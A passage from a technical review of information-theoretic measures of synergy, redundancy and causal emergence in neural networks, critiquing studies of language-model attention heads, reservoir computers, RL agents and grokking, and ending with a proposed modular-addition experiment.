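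The error bands in the plots show how much the estimate varied when the researchers changed the order of the three scores in the formula. The true O-information is the same in every order, so the bands reflect only inconsistency in the estimator. They don't measure variation between seeds, so they aren't evidence that the result is repeatable.

### How many neurons share a piece of information

Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations*, used PID instead of the O-information, with the correct label as the target. They asked how many neurons someone would need to observe, on average, to obtain a piece of information about that label. They call this number representational complexity:

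$$C = \frac{1}{I(S;Y)}\sum_\alpha \Pi_\alpha\,m_\alpha$$

Here $S$ stands for all the neurons in a layer and $Y$ for the label. $\Pi_\alpha$ is the amount of information in one part of the decomposition, and $m_\alpha$ is the size of the smallest group of neurons that provides it. Information available either from neuron 1 alone or from neurons 2 and 3 together has $m_\alpha = 1$. If single neurons provide 0.6 bits of a layer's information and only pairs provide the other 0.4 bits, the layer's complexity is $0.6\times1+0.4\times2 = 1.4$.

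Ehrlich and colleagues avoided the problem of infinite information by limiting each neuron to four or eight possible values during both training and analysis. They also made some layers only five neurons wide so that they could calculate every term. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, repeating the training from 20 random starting points. Complexity fell during training and was lower in later layers. In a network that classified small colour photographs, complexity stayed level or rose slightly for about the first ten epochs, then fell.

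$C$ can fall even if the amount of synergy stays the same, because $C$ is an average over all the information in the layer. Suppose an early checkpoint carries 0.6 bits about the digit, half of it available only from pairs of neurons. Its complexity is 1.5. If a later checkpoint carries 3.3 bits, with 0.3 bits still available only from pairs, its complexity is 1.09. The average falls because single neurons now provide 3 bits instead of 0.3.

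A fall in complexity $C$ also does not show that a network generalises. When Ehrlich and colleagues assigned the digit labels at random, the network could only memorise them. Complexity peaked around epoch 200, as training accuracy rose, and then fell on the training images. It stayed much higher on the test images, which also had random labels. With the correct labels, the gap between training and test images was smaller. This gap may be a more useful sign of overfitting than complexity on the training images alone, although Ehrlich and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from it.

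For wider layers, they combined neurons into groups of $d$ and treated each group as one source. If this gives a complexity of $\tilde C$, the true value lies between $\tilde C$ and $d\tilde C$. A result of 1.3 for pairs of neurons means the true value is between 1.3 and 2.6, but the same result for groups of 100 means it is between 1.3 and 130. The method therefore gives little information about layers as wide as those in language models.

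### Learning several tasks

A network might need more synergy if it has to combine several kinds of information. Proca, Rosas and colleagues tested this in *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks* (2022), using networks with one or two layers of ten neurons and ten seeds per experiment. They took pairs of neurons in one layer as sources and the whole next layer as the target, and reported synergy as a share of total information.

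In one experiment, agents in a simulated 3D world had to move forwards or backwards to find a reward. The correct direction was the XOR of two bits, represented by the types of the surrounding barriers. Synergy increased when the agents moved on to a three-bit version, even though they did not learn it perfectly. It did not increase significantly when the only change was a longer walk to the reward.

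In another experiment, Proca and colleagues trained networks to decide which of two signals was stronger. The signals came in two modalities, which were separate sets of inputs. Each network learned two tasks that used either the same modality or different ones, and it trained on them either one after the other or mixed together. When the tasks used different modalities, mixed training gave higher accuracy and more synergy than sequential training, which caused some forgetting of the first task. When the tasks used the same modality, the order made little difference.

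These results link synergy to using more sources of information, but not necessarily to combining them. Because MMI produces false synergy between independent sources, a network's measured synergy could rise just because separate neurons keep information about each modality.

Proca and colleagues used $I_{\min}$ as well as MMI to check the experiments with barriers, but $I_{\min}$ produces the same error. They used only MMI for the experiments with two modalities.

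They also removed neurons from networks that had learned COPY or XOR. Removing the most synergistic neurons first did more damage than removing the least synergistic ones first, especially for XOR. Part of this difference may come from inactive neurons, because a neuron that is always zero has no synergy with any other and removing it has no effect. Comparing neurons that carry similar amounts of information would be a fairer test of whether synergy makes a neuron important.

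Proca and colleagues also found that dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step, increased redundancy in the hidden layers. COPY networks trained this way could lose more than half of their neurons before performance suffered, but XOR networks remained sensitive to losing synergistic neurons. This fits the expectation that redundant copies protect a network against the loss of a part.

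### Synergistic middle layers in language models

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, looked for a similar division of labour in open language models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. Their procedure was:

1. Give the model 60 prompts, ranging from correcting grammar to describing how humans might live underwater, and let it write 100 tokens in response to each.
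2. At each token, record the norm of every attention head's output.
3. For each pair of heads, use ΦID to calculate persistent synergy ($\mathrm{Syn}\to\mathrm{Syn}$) and persistent redundancy ($\mathrm{Red}\to\mathrm{Red}$).
4. Average each head's values over all the pairs it belongs to.
5. Rank the heads by synergy and again by redundancy, then subtract the second rank from the first.

Heads in the middle layers scored highest, and heads in the early and late layers scored lowest. The researchers found the same pattern in a DeepSeek model when they compared experts instead of heads. They call the middle layers a synergistic core, by analogy with a human brain study that found more synergy in regions associated with complex thought and more redundancy in sensory and motor regions.

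To test whether training produces this pattern, the researchers repeated the analysis on checkpoints of the 1-billion-weight Pythia model. At the earliest steps, scores varied across the layers without a clear pattern. As training continued, the middle layers gradually developed the highest scores. The transformer architecture was the same at every checkpoint, so it alone does not explain the pattern.

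The scores show only how heads compare with one another. Suppose three heads have average synergies of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.30 bits and redundancies of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 bits. If the highest value is ranked 3, subtracting each head's redundancy rank from its synergy rank gives scores of 2, 0 and −2. The third head counts as redundant even though it has twice as much synergy as redundancy. The scores would be the same if every value were a hundred times smaller. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same two ΦID terms but subtracts the amounts of information instead of the ranks, which preserves differences in size.

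*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) offers weak further support for redundancy in early layers. It uses a different measure, which compares the information shared by three heads with the total for their pairs. In all three models, every group of three heads it measured appeared redundant. In the first layer of BERT, however, nearly every pair of heads had the same value, 6.215. This is the natural logarithm of 500, the most information that 500 distinct samples can show. If the analysis used 500 samples, the estimate may have reached its maximum, and the apparent redundancy would be weak evidence about the heads.

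### Other explanations for the pattern

The evidence for development comes from one training run, so it cannot show how much the timing or shape of the pattern varies with the seed. The PolyPythias would be well suited to checking this, although their models are smaller.

The text may also have changed between checkpoints. If each checkpoint generated its own responses, as the models in the main analysis did, the early ones probably produced repetitive text, which Li and colleagues saw in their study of effective rank. Repetitive text could make the heads' activity repetitive too, so the scores might change during training partly because the text changed. Giving every checkpoint the same 100-token passages would remove this difference.

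A more serious problem is that the MMI version of ΦID can mistake persistence for synergy, as it did with the two unchanging bits. For two unrelated heads whose norms have Gaussian values, the size of the error depends only on the correlation between one token and the next:

| Correlation between successive tokens | Persistent synergy of two unrelated heads |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.06 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.42 bits |
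| 0.9 | 2.40 bits |

If activity in the middle layers changes more slowly over a text than activity in other layers, the heads there could get the highest synergy scores without interacting. Researchers could test this by pairing one head's activity during one response with another head's activity during a different response. This preserves how slowly each head's activity changes but removes any connection between the two heads within a response. If the middle layers still scored highest, their slower change would be a likely explanation.

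It is not clear which redundancy rule Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used. Their methods section gives the formula for $I_{\min}$, but Riedl and Rosas report that the team used MMI. Both rules can produce false synergy, so the result needs checking with a rule that does not.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the norm is a simplification. They also measured it before the model multiplies the head's output by a matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. This matrix can greatly reduce a head's influence, so *MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, first excludes heads that hardly affect the layer's final output. Without a similar step, two heads could have a high synergy score even if the rest of the model barely uses their output.

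Comparing only pairs of heads misses effects that involve three or more, and it can also overstate synergy. Ehrlich and colleagues point out that information which seems to require two neurons may also be available from a third neuron alone. They found the highest complexity early in training, so a pairwise analysis is likely to miss the most then. The language-model analysis also leaves out the MLPs, which contain a large share of the weights.

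### Removing and training synergistic heads

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues then tested whether the synergistic heads matter more for the model's behaviour. They removed heads in order, starting with the most synergistic, and this changed the model's next-token probabilities on the same text more than removing heads in random order did. They also added random noise to the weights of the 25% most synergistic heads. Accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems, fell more than when they added noise to randomly chosen heads. It fell least when they added noise to the most redundant heads.

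These results could reflect the position of the heads rather than their synergy. In a model with 16 layers of eight heads, 25% of the heads is 32, enough to fill four layers. Damaging 32 heads at random would affect about two in each layer, and the other heads in the layer might compensate. The most synergistic heads are concentrated in the middle layers, so damaging them could affect most of the heads in several neighbouring layers.

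Studies cited by Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues provide some evidence against this explanation, because removing middle layers in those studies reduced performance only a little. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the studies may have used tasks that need little integration of information. But mathematics could also depend heavily on the middle layers for reasons unrelated to synergy. Comparing high- and low-synergy heads from the same layers would separate the two explanations.

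They also fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model for mathematics, updating only the most synergistic half of its heads, the most redundant half or a random half. They trained each version five times. After supervised fine-tuning on example solutions, the three versions did not differ significantly on MATH. After reinforcement learning, the version with trained synergistic heads did best. Its lead over the random version was about 1.4 times the typical spread between runs, and its lead over the redundant version was about 5 times that spread.

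Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues interpret this as evidence that synergy helps models generalise, because earlier work suggests that reinforcement learning encourages generalisation while supervised fine-tuning encourages memorisation. However, the advantage over random heads is uncertain because each version had only five runs. A rough 95% interval extends from just above zero to about 2.7 times the spread. The researchers also reported each reinforcement learning run's best benchmark score between steps 2,500 and 5,000, which favours versions whose scores fluctuate more.

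The choice of heads may have mattered in supervised fine-tuning too, even though the difference there was not significant. With five runs per version, an observed difference of less than about 1.5 times the spread would not be significant in an ordinary $t$-test. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning also used different datasets. To show that synergy matters more in reinforcement learning, the researchers would need to directly compare the size of the advantage under the two methods, using the same problems. They would also need to choose the synergistic and redundant heads from the same layers, since training the middle of a model may help for reasons unrelated to synergy.

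## Testing whether the whole predicts more than its parts

Researchers who study causal emergence examine whether a macro variable, a quantity computed from the state of the whole system, reveals more about the system's future than its parts do. There are two main accounts. Erik Hoel and colleagues compare a detailed description of a system with a coarser one. Fernando Rosas, Pedro Mediano and colleagues compare a macro variable with the individual parts it is computed from.

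Both accounts define emergence in terms of prediction. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, instead defines it as novelty, meaning that the whole has a property its parts lack. McKenzie notes that nobody has established whether irreducibility or unpredictability is necessary or sufficient for novelty.

### Effective information

Imagine setting a system to each of its $n$ possible states equally often and recording which state comes next. Effective information (EI) is the mutual information between the state you set and the state that follows. As *Emergence as the conversion of information* (2021) explains, it equals determinism minus degeneracy:

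$$\mathrm{EI} = \big[\log_2 n - H(\text{next}\mid\text{current})\big] - \big[\log_2 n - H(\text{next})\big]$$

The first bracketed term, determinism, is high when each state has a predictable successor. The second, degeneracy, is high when many states lead to the same successor, so the previous state is hard to infer from the current one.

Imagine a system with four states. From state 1, 2 or 3, it moves to one of those three at random, and from state 4 it never leaves. If you set the system to each state equally often, all four states are equally likely to come next, so $H(\text{next})$ is 2 bits. Knowing the current state leaves $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits of uncertainty about the next state if the current state is 1, 2 or 3, and none if it is 4, for an average of 1.19 bits. EI is the difference between 2 and 1.19, or 0.81 bits.

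We can group states 1, 2 and 3 into a single macro state, A, and call state 4 B. Each always leads to itself, so if we set A and B equally often, EI is 1 bit. This is causal emergence in Hoel's account, because the coarse description has more EI than the detailed one.

Grouping removes noise in this example, but it can also remove degeneracy. If states 1, 2 and 3 all led to state 1 with certainty, the detailed EI would again be 0.81 bits and the grouped EI 1 bit. *When the map is better than the territory* (2016), by Hoel, describes a noiseless network of logic gates in which grouping raises EI from 2.43 to 3 bits by removing degeneracy.

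### Where the extra bits come from

Grouping cannot increase mutual information if the states keep the same probabilities. In the four-state system, the gain comes entirely from changing how often the experimenter sets each state. Setting the four original states equally often puts the system in A 75% of the time, and with those probabilities the grouped description also gives 0.81 bits. Setting A and B equally often means setting state 4 half the time, which would give 1 bit in the detailed description too.

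The extra 0.19 bits depend on setting all states equally often at each level, a choice that is especially hard to justify for a neural network. Ten on-off neurons have 1,024 joint states, and real inputs may produce only a few of them, but EI gives them all the same weight. *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025) still requires a choice, because it averages determinism over a distribution of causes that someone has to specify.

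The result also depends on the grouping. Grouping states 1 and 2 together and states 3 and 4 together lowers EI to 0.08 bits. State 3 usually leads to the first group and state 4 never does, so combining them discards the distinction that would help predict the next group. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) shows the same effect in a network of four binary variables, where one grouping raises EI above its original 1.15 bits and another does not. Four states can be grouped in 15 ways and ten states in 115,975, so when the probabilities are estimated, the best grouping found in a search may score highest partly by chance.

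It is also debatable whether this shows that the macro level has causal power of its own, since setting the system to A just means setting it to state 1, 2 or 3 at random. According to *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026), the theory uses interventions only to define EI, while the grouping itself acts on ordinary probabilities of states. I think the safest reading of a higher EI is that the coarse description predicts the effects of a particular set of interventions more reliably.

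### Unique predictive information

Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, argue that Hoel's framework rests on strong assumptions that real data rarely satisfy. Their account needs only observations of a system over time. They say one thing causes another if it helps to predict it, a sense of "causal" associated with the economist Clive Granger.

Let $\mathbf X_t$ be the state of all the parts at time $t$, and let $V_t$ be a macro variable. $V_t$ must be supervenient, meaning that it adds nothing to the prediction once the complete state $\mathbf X_t$ is known. It is causally emergent if it has unique information about the next state that no single part has:

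$$\mathrm{Un}(V_t;\mathbf X_{t+1}\mid \mathbf X_t) > 0$$

A stricter version also rules out information that any pair of parts has, or any group up to a chosen size.

The first condition is easy to break by accident. If a researcher records only the norms of attention heads' outputs but computes $V$ from the full output vectors, $V$ may predict something that all the norms together do not. This would be because the recording omits the vectors' directions, not because of emergence.

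Rosas and colleagues prove that a system has an emergent macro variable if and only if its parts carry synergistic information about its next state. Someone without a candidate for $V$ can therefore look for synergy directly, although the amount they find depends on how they define redundancy.

The answer also depends on what counts as a part. In a three-bit version of the earlier preserved-parity example, only the parity is predictable. But the same system can be described by its parity and its first two bits, which together determine the third. The parity is then one of the parts, so it no longer predicts more than every part. Two researchers could disagree about the same layer for the same reason if one records neurons and the other records features.

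### A score that errs on the low side

Unique information is hard to calculate for many parts, so Rosas and colleagues proposed a simpler score:

$$\Psi = I(V_t;V_{t+1}) - \sum_i I(X_t^i;V_{t+1})$$

$\Psi$ measures how well the macro variable $V$ predicts its own next value, minus how well each part predicts that value. For the three bits with preserved parity, $V$ is the parity. The current parity provides 1 bit of information about the next parity, and each of the three bits alone provides none, so $\Psi = 1$.

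Suppose instead that the three bits are copies of one random bit that never changes, and let $V$ be that bit. $V$ again gives 1 bit of information about its own future, but each of the three parts also gives 1 bit about $V$'s future, so the score is $1-3=-2$.

The copies all provide the same bit, and $\Psi$ subtracts it three times. The sum can therefore overstate, but never understate, what the single parts provide. If $V$ predicts more than the sum, it must contain some information that no single part provides, so a positive score is sufficient for emergence. A negative score is inconclusive. For example, suppose each part holds a copy of the shared bit and a second bit, and the parity of the second bits persists. $V$ can then consist of the shared bit and the parity, which gives a score of $2-3=-1$ even though the parity is as emergent as before.

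### Adding back what was subtracted twice

Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, correct for this overcounting. With $n$ parts, $\Psi$ subtracts information that all of them share $n$ times instead of once, so their first correction adds it back $n-1$ times:

$$\Psi_{\text{corrected}} = \Psi + (n-1)\,\mathrm{Red}(X_t^1,\ldots,X_t^n;V_{t+1})$$

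Further corrections deal with information that smaller groups share. They all require a redundancy rule, which the original score does not. Sas and colleagues used MMI. For five systems with three parts, this gives, in bits:

| What persists | Macro variable $V$ | $\Psi$ | Corrected $\Psi$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the parity | The parity | 1 | 1 |
| Three copies of one bit | The shared bit | −2 | 0 |
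| A shared bit and a parity | Both | −1 | 1 |
| Three independent bits | All three bits | 0 | 2 |
| Three independent bits | The number of ones | 0.88 | 1.50 |

The correction works well in the first three rows. In the fourth, it creates 2 bits of apparent emergence in a system whose parts never interact, which is the usual MMI error with independent sources. With MMI, a positive corrected score is therefore weaker evidence of emergence than a positive $\Psi$ was meant to be.

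The last row shows a limit of $\Psi$ itself. Each bit keeps its value regardless of the others, but predicting the number of ones requires all three, so the score is positive without any correction. BROJA would assign no synergy to two such bits as predictors of their joint next state, so whether this counts as emergence depends on the rule. Whenever $V$ is a sum or an average, researchers should compare its score with that of unrelated parts.

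Sas and colleagues tested the correction on simulated flocks of ten birds, using the flock's centre of mass as $V$. The first correction raised the average $\Psi$ from −1.39 to 0.66 for a tightly ordered flock and from 0.63 to 0.78 for a looser one. A third flock, whose birds moved almost at random, scored 0.34 before correction, as one might expect from averaging nearly independent parts. In six groups of ten real fish, the average rose from −0.01 to 0.98. With all the corrections, the tightly ordered flock scored higher than the looser one, reversing their original ranking.

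### Effective information in small classifiers

In *Examining the Causal Structures of Deep Neural Networks Using Information Theory*, Marrow, Michaud and Hoel (2020) measured the effective information (EI) of each layer during training. They replaced a layer's activity with independent random values, recorded the next layer's response, and used bins to estimate the mutual information between the random values and the response. Because the values are random, the result does not depend on a dataset.

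They trained one kind of network to classify iris flowers and another to recognise the digits 0 to 4 in 5-by-5-pixel images. Apart from the digit network's 25 inputs, no layer had more than six neurons. In three runs of each, EI changed most when the loss was falling fastest, and was mostly flat once the networks began to overfit. When they gave the digit network five hidden layers, it was no more accurate, and the layers' EI components changed little during training.

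The match with the loss curve is weak evidence that EI captures something specific about learning. Weights tend to change most while the loss is falling quickly, so many other quantities computed from them would change at the same time. The estimate for the digit network's first layer is also doubtful. Marrow and colleagues used 10 million random samples and showed that this was enough for layers up to six neurons wide. But this layer has 25 inputs, which even with only two bins each have 34 million combinations, more than three times the number of samples.

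The experiment tracks EI during training but does not test for causal emergence in Hoel's sense, because it does not compare each layer with a grouped version of itself.

### Generalising to new dynamical systems

Most later studies use $\Psi$ or related measures. In *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, Rajpal and Goodman (2026) trained a network to predict the next step of a moving point. The point followed one of three sets of equations, such as the chaotic Lorenz system, and a random rotation turned its three coordinates into ten noisy inputs. The researchers tested the network on new rotations and on three other sets of equations.

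The network was a reservoir computer, in which a fixed recurrent network feeds a small trainable part. Here, 500 fixed neurons fed a trainable bottleneck layer, followed by a linear readout. The network succeeded on both tests with the bottleneck but failed both without it, even though it still learned its training data.

Rajpal and Goodman used the three directions along which the bottleneck's activity varied most as $V$, and the 500 reservoir neurons as the parts. Over 100 epochs, the prediction error fell steadily, while $\Psi$ first fell and then rose to its highest value. Across the trained networks, error was lower when $V$ predicted itself well and, for a given level of self-prediction, when single neurons predicted $V$ poorly. They found a similar fall and rise in $\Psi$ in recordings from eight rats learning a maze.

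Three details limit what the curve can show:

- The plots divide $\Psi$ by its absolute value at the first epoch. A rise from −100 to −60 bits would appear as a rise from −1 to −0.6, and neither value would establish emergence.
- The reservoir's weights never change, so training changes only how the bottleneck combines its neurons. The rise in $\Psi$ belongs to that combination and not to new interactions among the neurons.
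- The estimates assume Gaussian activity and detect only linear relationships. They would miss a preserved parity but would reward a $V$ that averages many weak predictors, much like the count of ones.

The comparison without a bottleneck shows that the bottleneck matters for generalisation in this setup, but it does not establish that $\Psi$ matters. Rajpal and Goodman leave open whether emergence is necessary.

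### Selecting networks for emergence

Tolle, Luppi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving reservoir computers reveal bidirectional coupling between predictive power and emergent dynamics*, manipulated $\Psi$ directly. Their reservoirs had 100 neurons and forecast chaotic systems by feeding each prediction back in as the next input, with the forecast as $V$. An evolutionary algorithm adjusted the settings of ten populations of 100 reservoirs over 3,000 generations.

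$\Psi$ rose when the algorithm selected for low error, and error fell, apart from some brief spikes, when it selected for high $\Psi$. Among 4,000 reservoirs with random settings, forecasts with a positive $\Psi$ were also more likely to succeed, and typically did so more than 80% of the time. Wiring the reservoirs like a human brain made no significant difference to success or emergence.

Some of this link comes from the choice of $V$. An accurate forecast of a smoothly moving system will predict its own next value well, which raises the first term of $\Psi$. But single neurons also became worse at predicting the forecast, so the first term does not explain the whole increase.

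As a control, Tolle and colleagues shuffled the trained readout weights, which lowered $\Psi$ substantially. In the reservoir selected for high $\Psi$, trained readouts almost always gave a positive score and shuffled ones never did, so randomly mixing the same neurons is not enough to produce a positive score. However, the forecast also drives the reservoir, so shuffling probably changed the neurons' activity as well as how the readout combined it.

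### Reinforcement-learning agents

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. Pigozzi and Levin (2026), in *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis*, trained agents in six simulated environments, with tasks ranging from balancing a pole to surviving in a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. They used two learning algorithms and two architectures in each environment, with ten random seeds per combination.

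The study measured emergence with ΦID by adding up the information that the whole carries about the next state of the parts and of the whole. To make the calculation manageable, it split a layer of 64 neurons into two groups and averaged the activity in each. Averaging can discard synergy between neurons in the same group.

Pigozzi and Levin then tried to predict each run's final reward from the first 20% of training. Emergence predicted it better than the best of five standard measures, including entropy and effective dimension, in all six environments. The five measures combined did better than emergence in four environments, equally well in one and worse in one. Adding emergence to these five measures improved the predictions in three environments and made no significant difference in the other three.

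That is some evidence that the measure adds information, but the test has weaknesses. The 40 runs in each environment mix four combinations of algorithm and architecture, so a predictor could do well just by distinguishing those combinations. The comparison also omits the most obvious predictor, the reward early in training. Pigozzi and Levin say that their results cannot establish whether emergence drives learning.

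Another test measured whether emergence changed in the direction associated with higher reward. On a scale from −1 to 1, emergence scored between 0.35 and 1.00 in five environments and −0.95 in the Minecraft-like one. Standard measures did not score significantly differently from emergence.

### Training a network to find the macro variable

Choosing $V$ by hand could miss the emergent variable. McSharry, Kaplanis and colleagues (*Learning diverse causally emergent representations from time series data*, 2024) instead trained a network to compute a $V$ with the highest possible $\Psi$. Other networks, called critics, estimated the mutual informations.

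The first test used strings of bits for which the answer was known. The parity of all the bits except the last stayed the same 99% of the time from one step to the next, and so did the last bit. The last bit is predictable but not emergent, because it is one of the parts. The parity has a $\Psi$ of 0.92 bits, and the network found both the parity and this value.

Without the penalty for information in single parts, the network learned the last bit instead. An ordinary recurrent network trained to predict the next string also learned the last bit and almost nothing about the parity. A network can therefore predict well without finding an emergent variable. The recurrent network's representation and the learned $V$ together gave more information about the future than either alone.

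A second network was then trained to find a variable independent of the first. It found an unplanned one, the parity of the whole string, which stays the same about 98% of the time.

This method can overestimate $\Psi$ because the first network may learn to exploit the critics' mistakes, causing them to underestimate what single parts predict. To check for this, McSharry and colleagues froze $V$, retrained the critics and calculated the corrected score. It was positive for three kinds of brain recording, with averages from 1.2 to 3.3. But this check uses MMI, so independent signals could also pass it. Running the whole procedure on recordings shifted in time relative to one another would show how high a score unrelated signals can reach.

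### What counts as time

These measures all compare a state with the next one, but the studies use different kinds of step:

| Study | Parts | Macro variable | One step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marrow and colleagues | Neurons in a layer | None | From one layer to the next |
| Rajpal and Goodman | 500 reservoir neurons | Main directions in the bottleneck | The next input |
| Tolle and colleagues | 100 reservoir neurons | The forecast | The next forecast |
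| Pigozzi and Levin | Two groups of neurons | None chosen in advance | The next moment in an episode |
| McSharry and colleagues | Bits, cells or brain signals | Learned | The next observation |

Unlike a feedforward network, a recurrent network has a natural time step, because its activity at one moment directly affects its activity at the next. Half of Pigozzi and Levin's agents had no memory, so their activity at one moment could affect their activity at the next only through their actions and the environment. If a simulated robot moves slowly, the agent's activity will also change slowly, and some of the "self-prediction" will come from the robot's slow movement.

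Using layers as time steps follows the order of computation. But $V$ has to mean the same thing in both layers, and neuron 5 in one layer doesn't correspond to neuron 5 in the next. A transformer's residual stream is a better candidate, since every layer adds to the same list of numbers.

When tokens are the time steps, as in the study of the synergistic core, a head's output at one token can affect the same head's output at the next only through the token the model writes. The two outputs may still be related because they depend on much of the same text, so a persistent topic could make a macro variable appear to predict its own future.

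The training step is the natural unit of time for testing whether a macro variable predicts how a network will develop. The weights, the optimiser's memory and the next batch of data determine each step, but most studies record activity instead. One run provides only one history, so the test needs many runs. A researcher could train with 200 seeds, record the same quantities at steps 1,000 and 2,000 of every run, and test whether a macro variable at step 1,000 predicts its own value at step 2,000 better than the parts do. None of the five studies does this. In a transformer, the test would also require matching heads between runs by their roles.

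## Testing whether a measure predicts or causes a capability

If synergy, the LLC or a macro variable changes around the time a model's skill jumps, the measure describes the jump. To forecast the jump, a researcher has to predict when it will happen using only earlier checkpoints. To show that the measured property causes the jump, the researcher has to change that property and see whether the model then learns the skill earlier, later or not at all.

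A measure can predict a capability without causing it, just as a falling barometer forecasts rain. Evidence about causes doesn't always allow prediction either. Baherwani and colleagues brought skills out early by patching in attention patterns from a later checkpoint, but this can't forecast the skills because the later checkpoint has to exist already.

### A ladder of evidence

Riedl and Rosas rank claims about synergy on a ladder with five rungs. They apply it to the synergistic core, the group of middle-layer attention heads that Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues identified in language models:

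| Rung | Question | Evidence for the synergistic core |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Is there synergy? | Synergy scores for pairs of heads |
| Localisation | Where is it? | The highest scores are in the middle layers |
| Causal identification | Does behaviour depend on it? | Removing synergistic heads does more damage |
| Control | Can someone use it to change the outcome? | Reinforcement learning works better on synergistic heads than on redundant ones |
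| Prediction | Does it correctly predict new results? | Only conjectures so far |

The ladder sorts evidence by kind rather than strength. For instance, the damage from removing synergistic heads might come from their position in neighbouring layers rather than their synergy. A measure can also forecast well without any evidence on the two rungs below prediction, as the barometer does.

### Does emergence require synergy?

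Riedl and Rosas want claims of emergence to rest on one criterion, synergy about outcomes that matter to the task. They want this because people now use "emergence" for things as different as interactions between attention heads, teams of AI agents that outperform single agents, and people who do better with an AI's help. Without a shared criterion, Riedl and Rosas say, nobody can compare or properly dispute these claims.

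The paper defends partial information decomposition (PID) against the objection that simpler measures would suffice and take less computation. It replies that simpler measures mix synergy with redundancy, and that PID is still useful for explaining what they capture. It gives much the same answer to people who prefer the O-information. But it also accepts that studies of many heads or agents have to rely on such summaries, which is a substantial concession. For large networks, the proposal therefore serves more as a vocabulary than as a method of measurement.

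Other researchers already describe higher-order interactions with hypergraphs or look for macro variables with causal abstraction. Riedl and Rosas consider these approaches complementary, since none of them identifies which kind of information an interaction carries about a target. They also acknowledge that heads, agents and human–AI pairs work very differently, and they consider it an empirical question whether one framework helps with all of them.

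The criterion may also be too easy to meet. In *Statistical Dark Matter*, Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2026) calculated the O-information of randomly chosen systems and found that synergy dominates in nearly all large ones. Among random Gaussian systems with eight variables, fewer than one in a thousand had a positive O-information. For ten variables, their formula gives an average of about −10 bits. They do not know whether synergy dominates real systems as strongly, but a negative value needs to be compared with random systems of the same size, as Riedl and Rosas recommend.

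Synergy also does not show that the parts interact in groups of three or more, because even a model with only pairwise interactions can have some synergy. *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* stresses that these measures describe how information is distributed, not what produced the distribution.

### The grokking conjecture

Riedl and Rosas conjecture that redundancy dominates while a network memorises, and that the balance shifts abruptly to synergy when the network generalises. They reason that synergistic information gives training almost no signal until several weights are coordinated, similar to the explanation for plateaus in parity tasks. They also predict that suppressing joint dependence during training would delay or prevent generalisation but leave memorisation intact.

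In the networks that Clauw and colleagues measured, synergy peaked before test accuracy rose. Synergy then fell while redundancy increased, so the shift during generalisation was the reverse of the conjectured one.

The structure of modular addition may help explain this order. With a modulus of 97, neither input number alone gives any information about the answer, but together they give all $\log_2 97 = 6.6$ bits, so the synergy between the inputs is complete before training begins. A hidden neuron that combines both numbers can carry some information about the answer by itself. As the network learns the rule, it might turn synergy between inputs into information that single neurons carry, and synergy between neurons could then fall.

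Riedl and Rosas propose a test. They would count the conjecture as confirmed if the hidden layer's O-information turned from positive to negative during the jump in test accuracy and penalising this change delayed the jump, and as falsified if the O-information drifted smoothly with training accuracy. An early peak in synergy followed by a fall fits neither outcome.

### A proposed study

The experiment proposed here has not been run. It would train a network with one hidden layer on addition modulo 97, as Clauw and colleagues did.

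The researchers would first use pilot runs to find a training-set size at which about half the seeds generalise within the training budget. They would then train networks from 200 new seeds with identical settings, so that no measure could predict generalisation just by detecting a difference in settings, such as excessive weight decay. They would add 50 runs with random answers, which a network can memorise but cannot generalise from. These runs would fail however long they trained, whereas an ordinary run that fails might have generalised with more training.

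**Predictions.** Before starting the 200 runs, the researchers would publish every measure, threshold and prediction. They might define the jump as the period from the last checkpoint below 10% test accuracy to the first above 90%. If the conjecture is right, synergy will rise and redundancy will fall during that period.

**Synergy and redundancy.** Each neuron would take one of four values during training, which keeps its information finite. The researchers would choose 500 random pairs of neurons at the start of each run and follow them throughout. They would use BROJA to estimate each pair's synergy and redundancy separately, with the correct answer as the target.

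The network has only 9,409 possible inputs, so the researchers could use all of them and avoid sampling error. Even so, two neurons unrelated to the answer would show about 0.07 bits more synergy than redundancy, because each answer belongs to only 97 sums, too few for chance patterns to average out. Repeating the calculation with shuffled answers would show how much to subtract.

Pairwise measurements can miss synergy in larger groups, so the researchers would also track the O-information and S-information of fixed groups of ten neurons. The S-information measures the total dependence within a group, including both redundancy and synergy. If the O-information falls while the S-information rises, synergy has probably increased. If both fall, the group has probably lost redundancy.

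The researchers would forecast whether and when each run will generalise, using synergy, weight norm, the LLC and a circuit-based progress measure separately, and compare the results. Each forecast would use only checkpoints up to a given step. The circuit measure would therefore have to use the trigonometric frequencies that are strongest at the current checkpoint, not those of the final network.

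Weight norm is an important baseline, but its usefulness varies. In a parity-matching task studied in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (Lin and Wang, 2026), weight norm stayed within about 4% of its starting value throughout a long plateau, and restricted loss, a progress measure, gave only about 50 epochs' warning. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) found that weight norm forecast grokking in ordinary runs but gave no warning when an intervention held it at a value that normally prevents generalisation.

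To suppress joint dependence, the researchers would shuffle each hidden neuron's activity among training examples with the same answer, using a different shuffle for every neuron. For example, 3 + 4 and 5 + 2 have the same answer, so after shuffling, the output layer might receive one neuron's response to 3 + 4 together with another neuron's response to 5 + 2.

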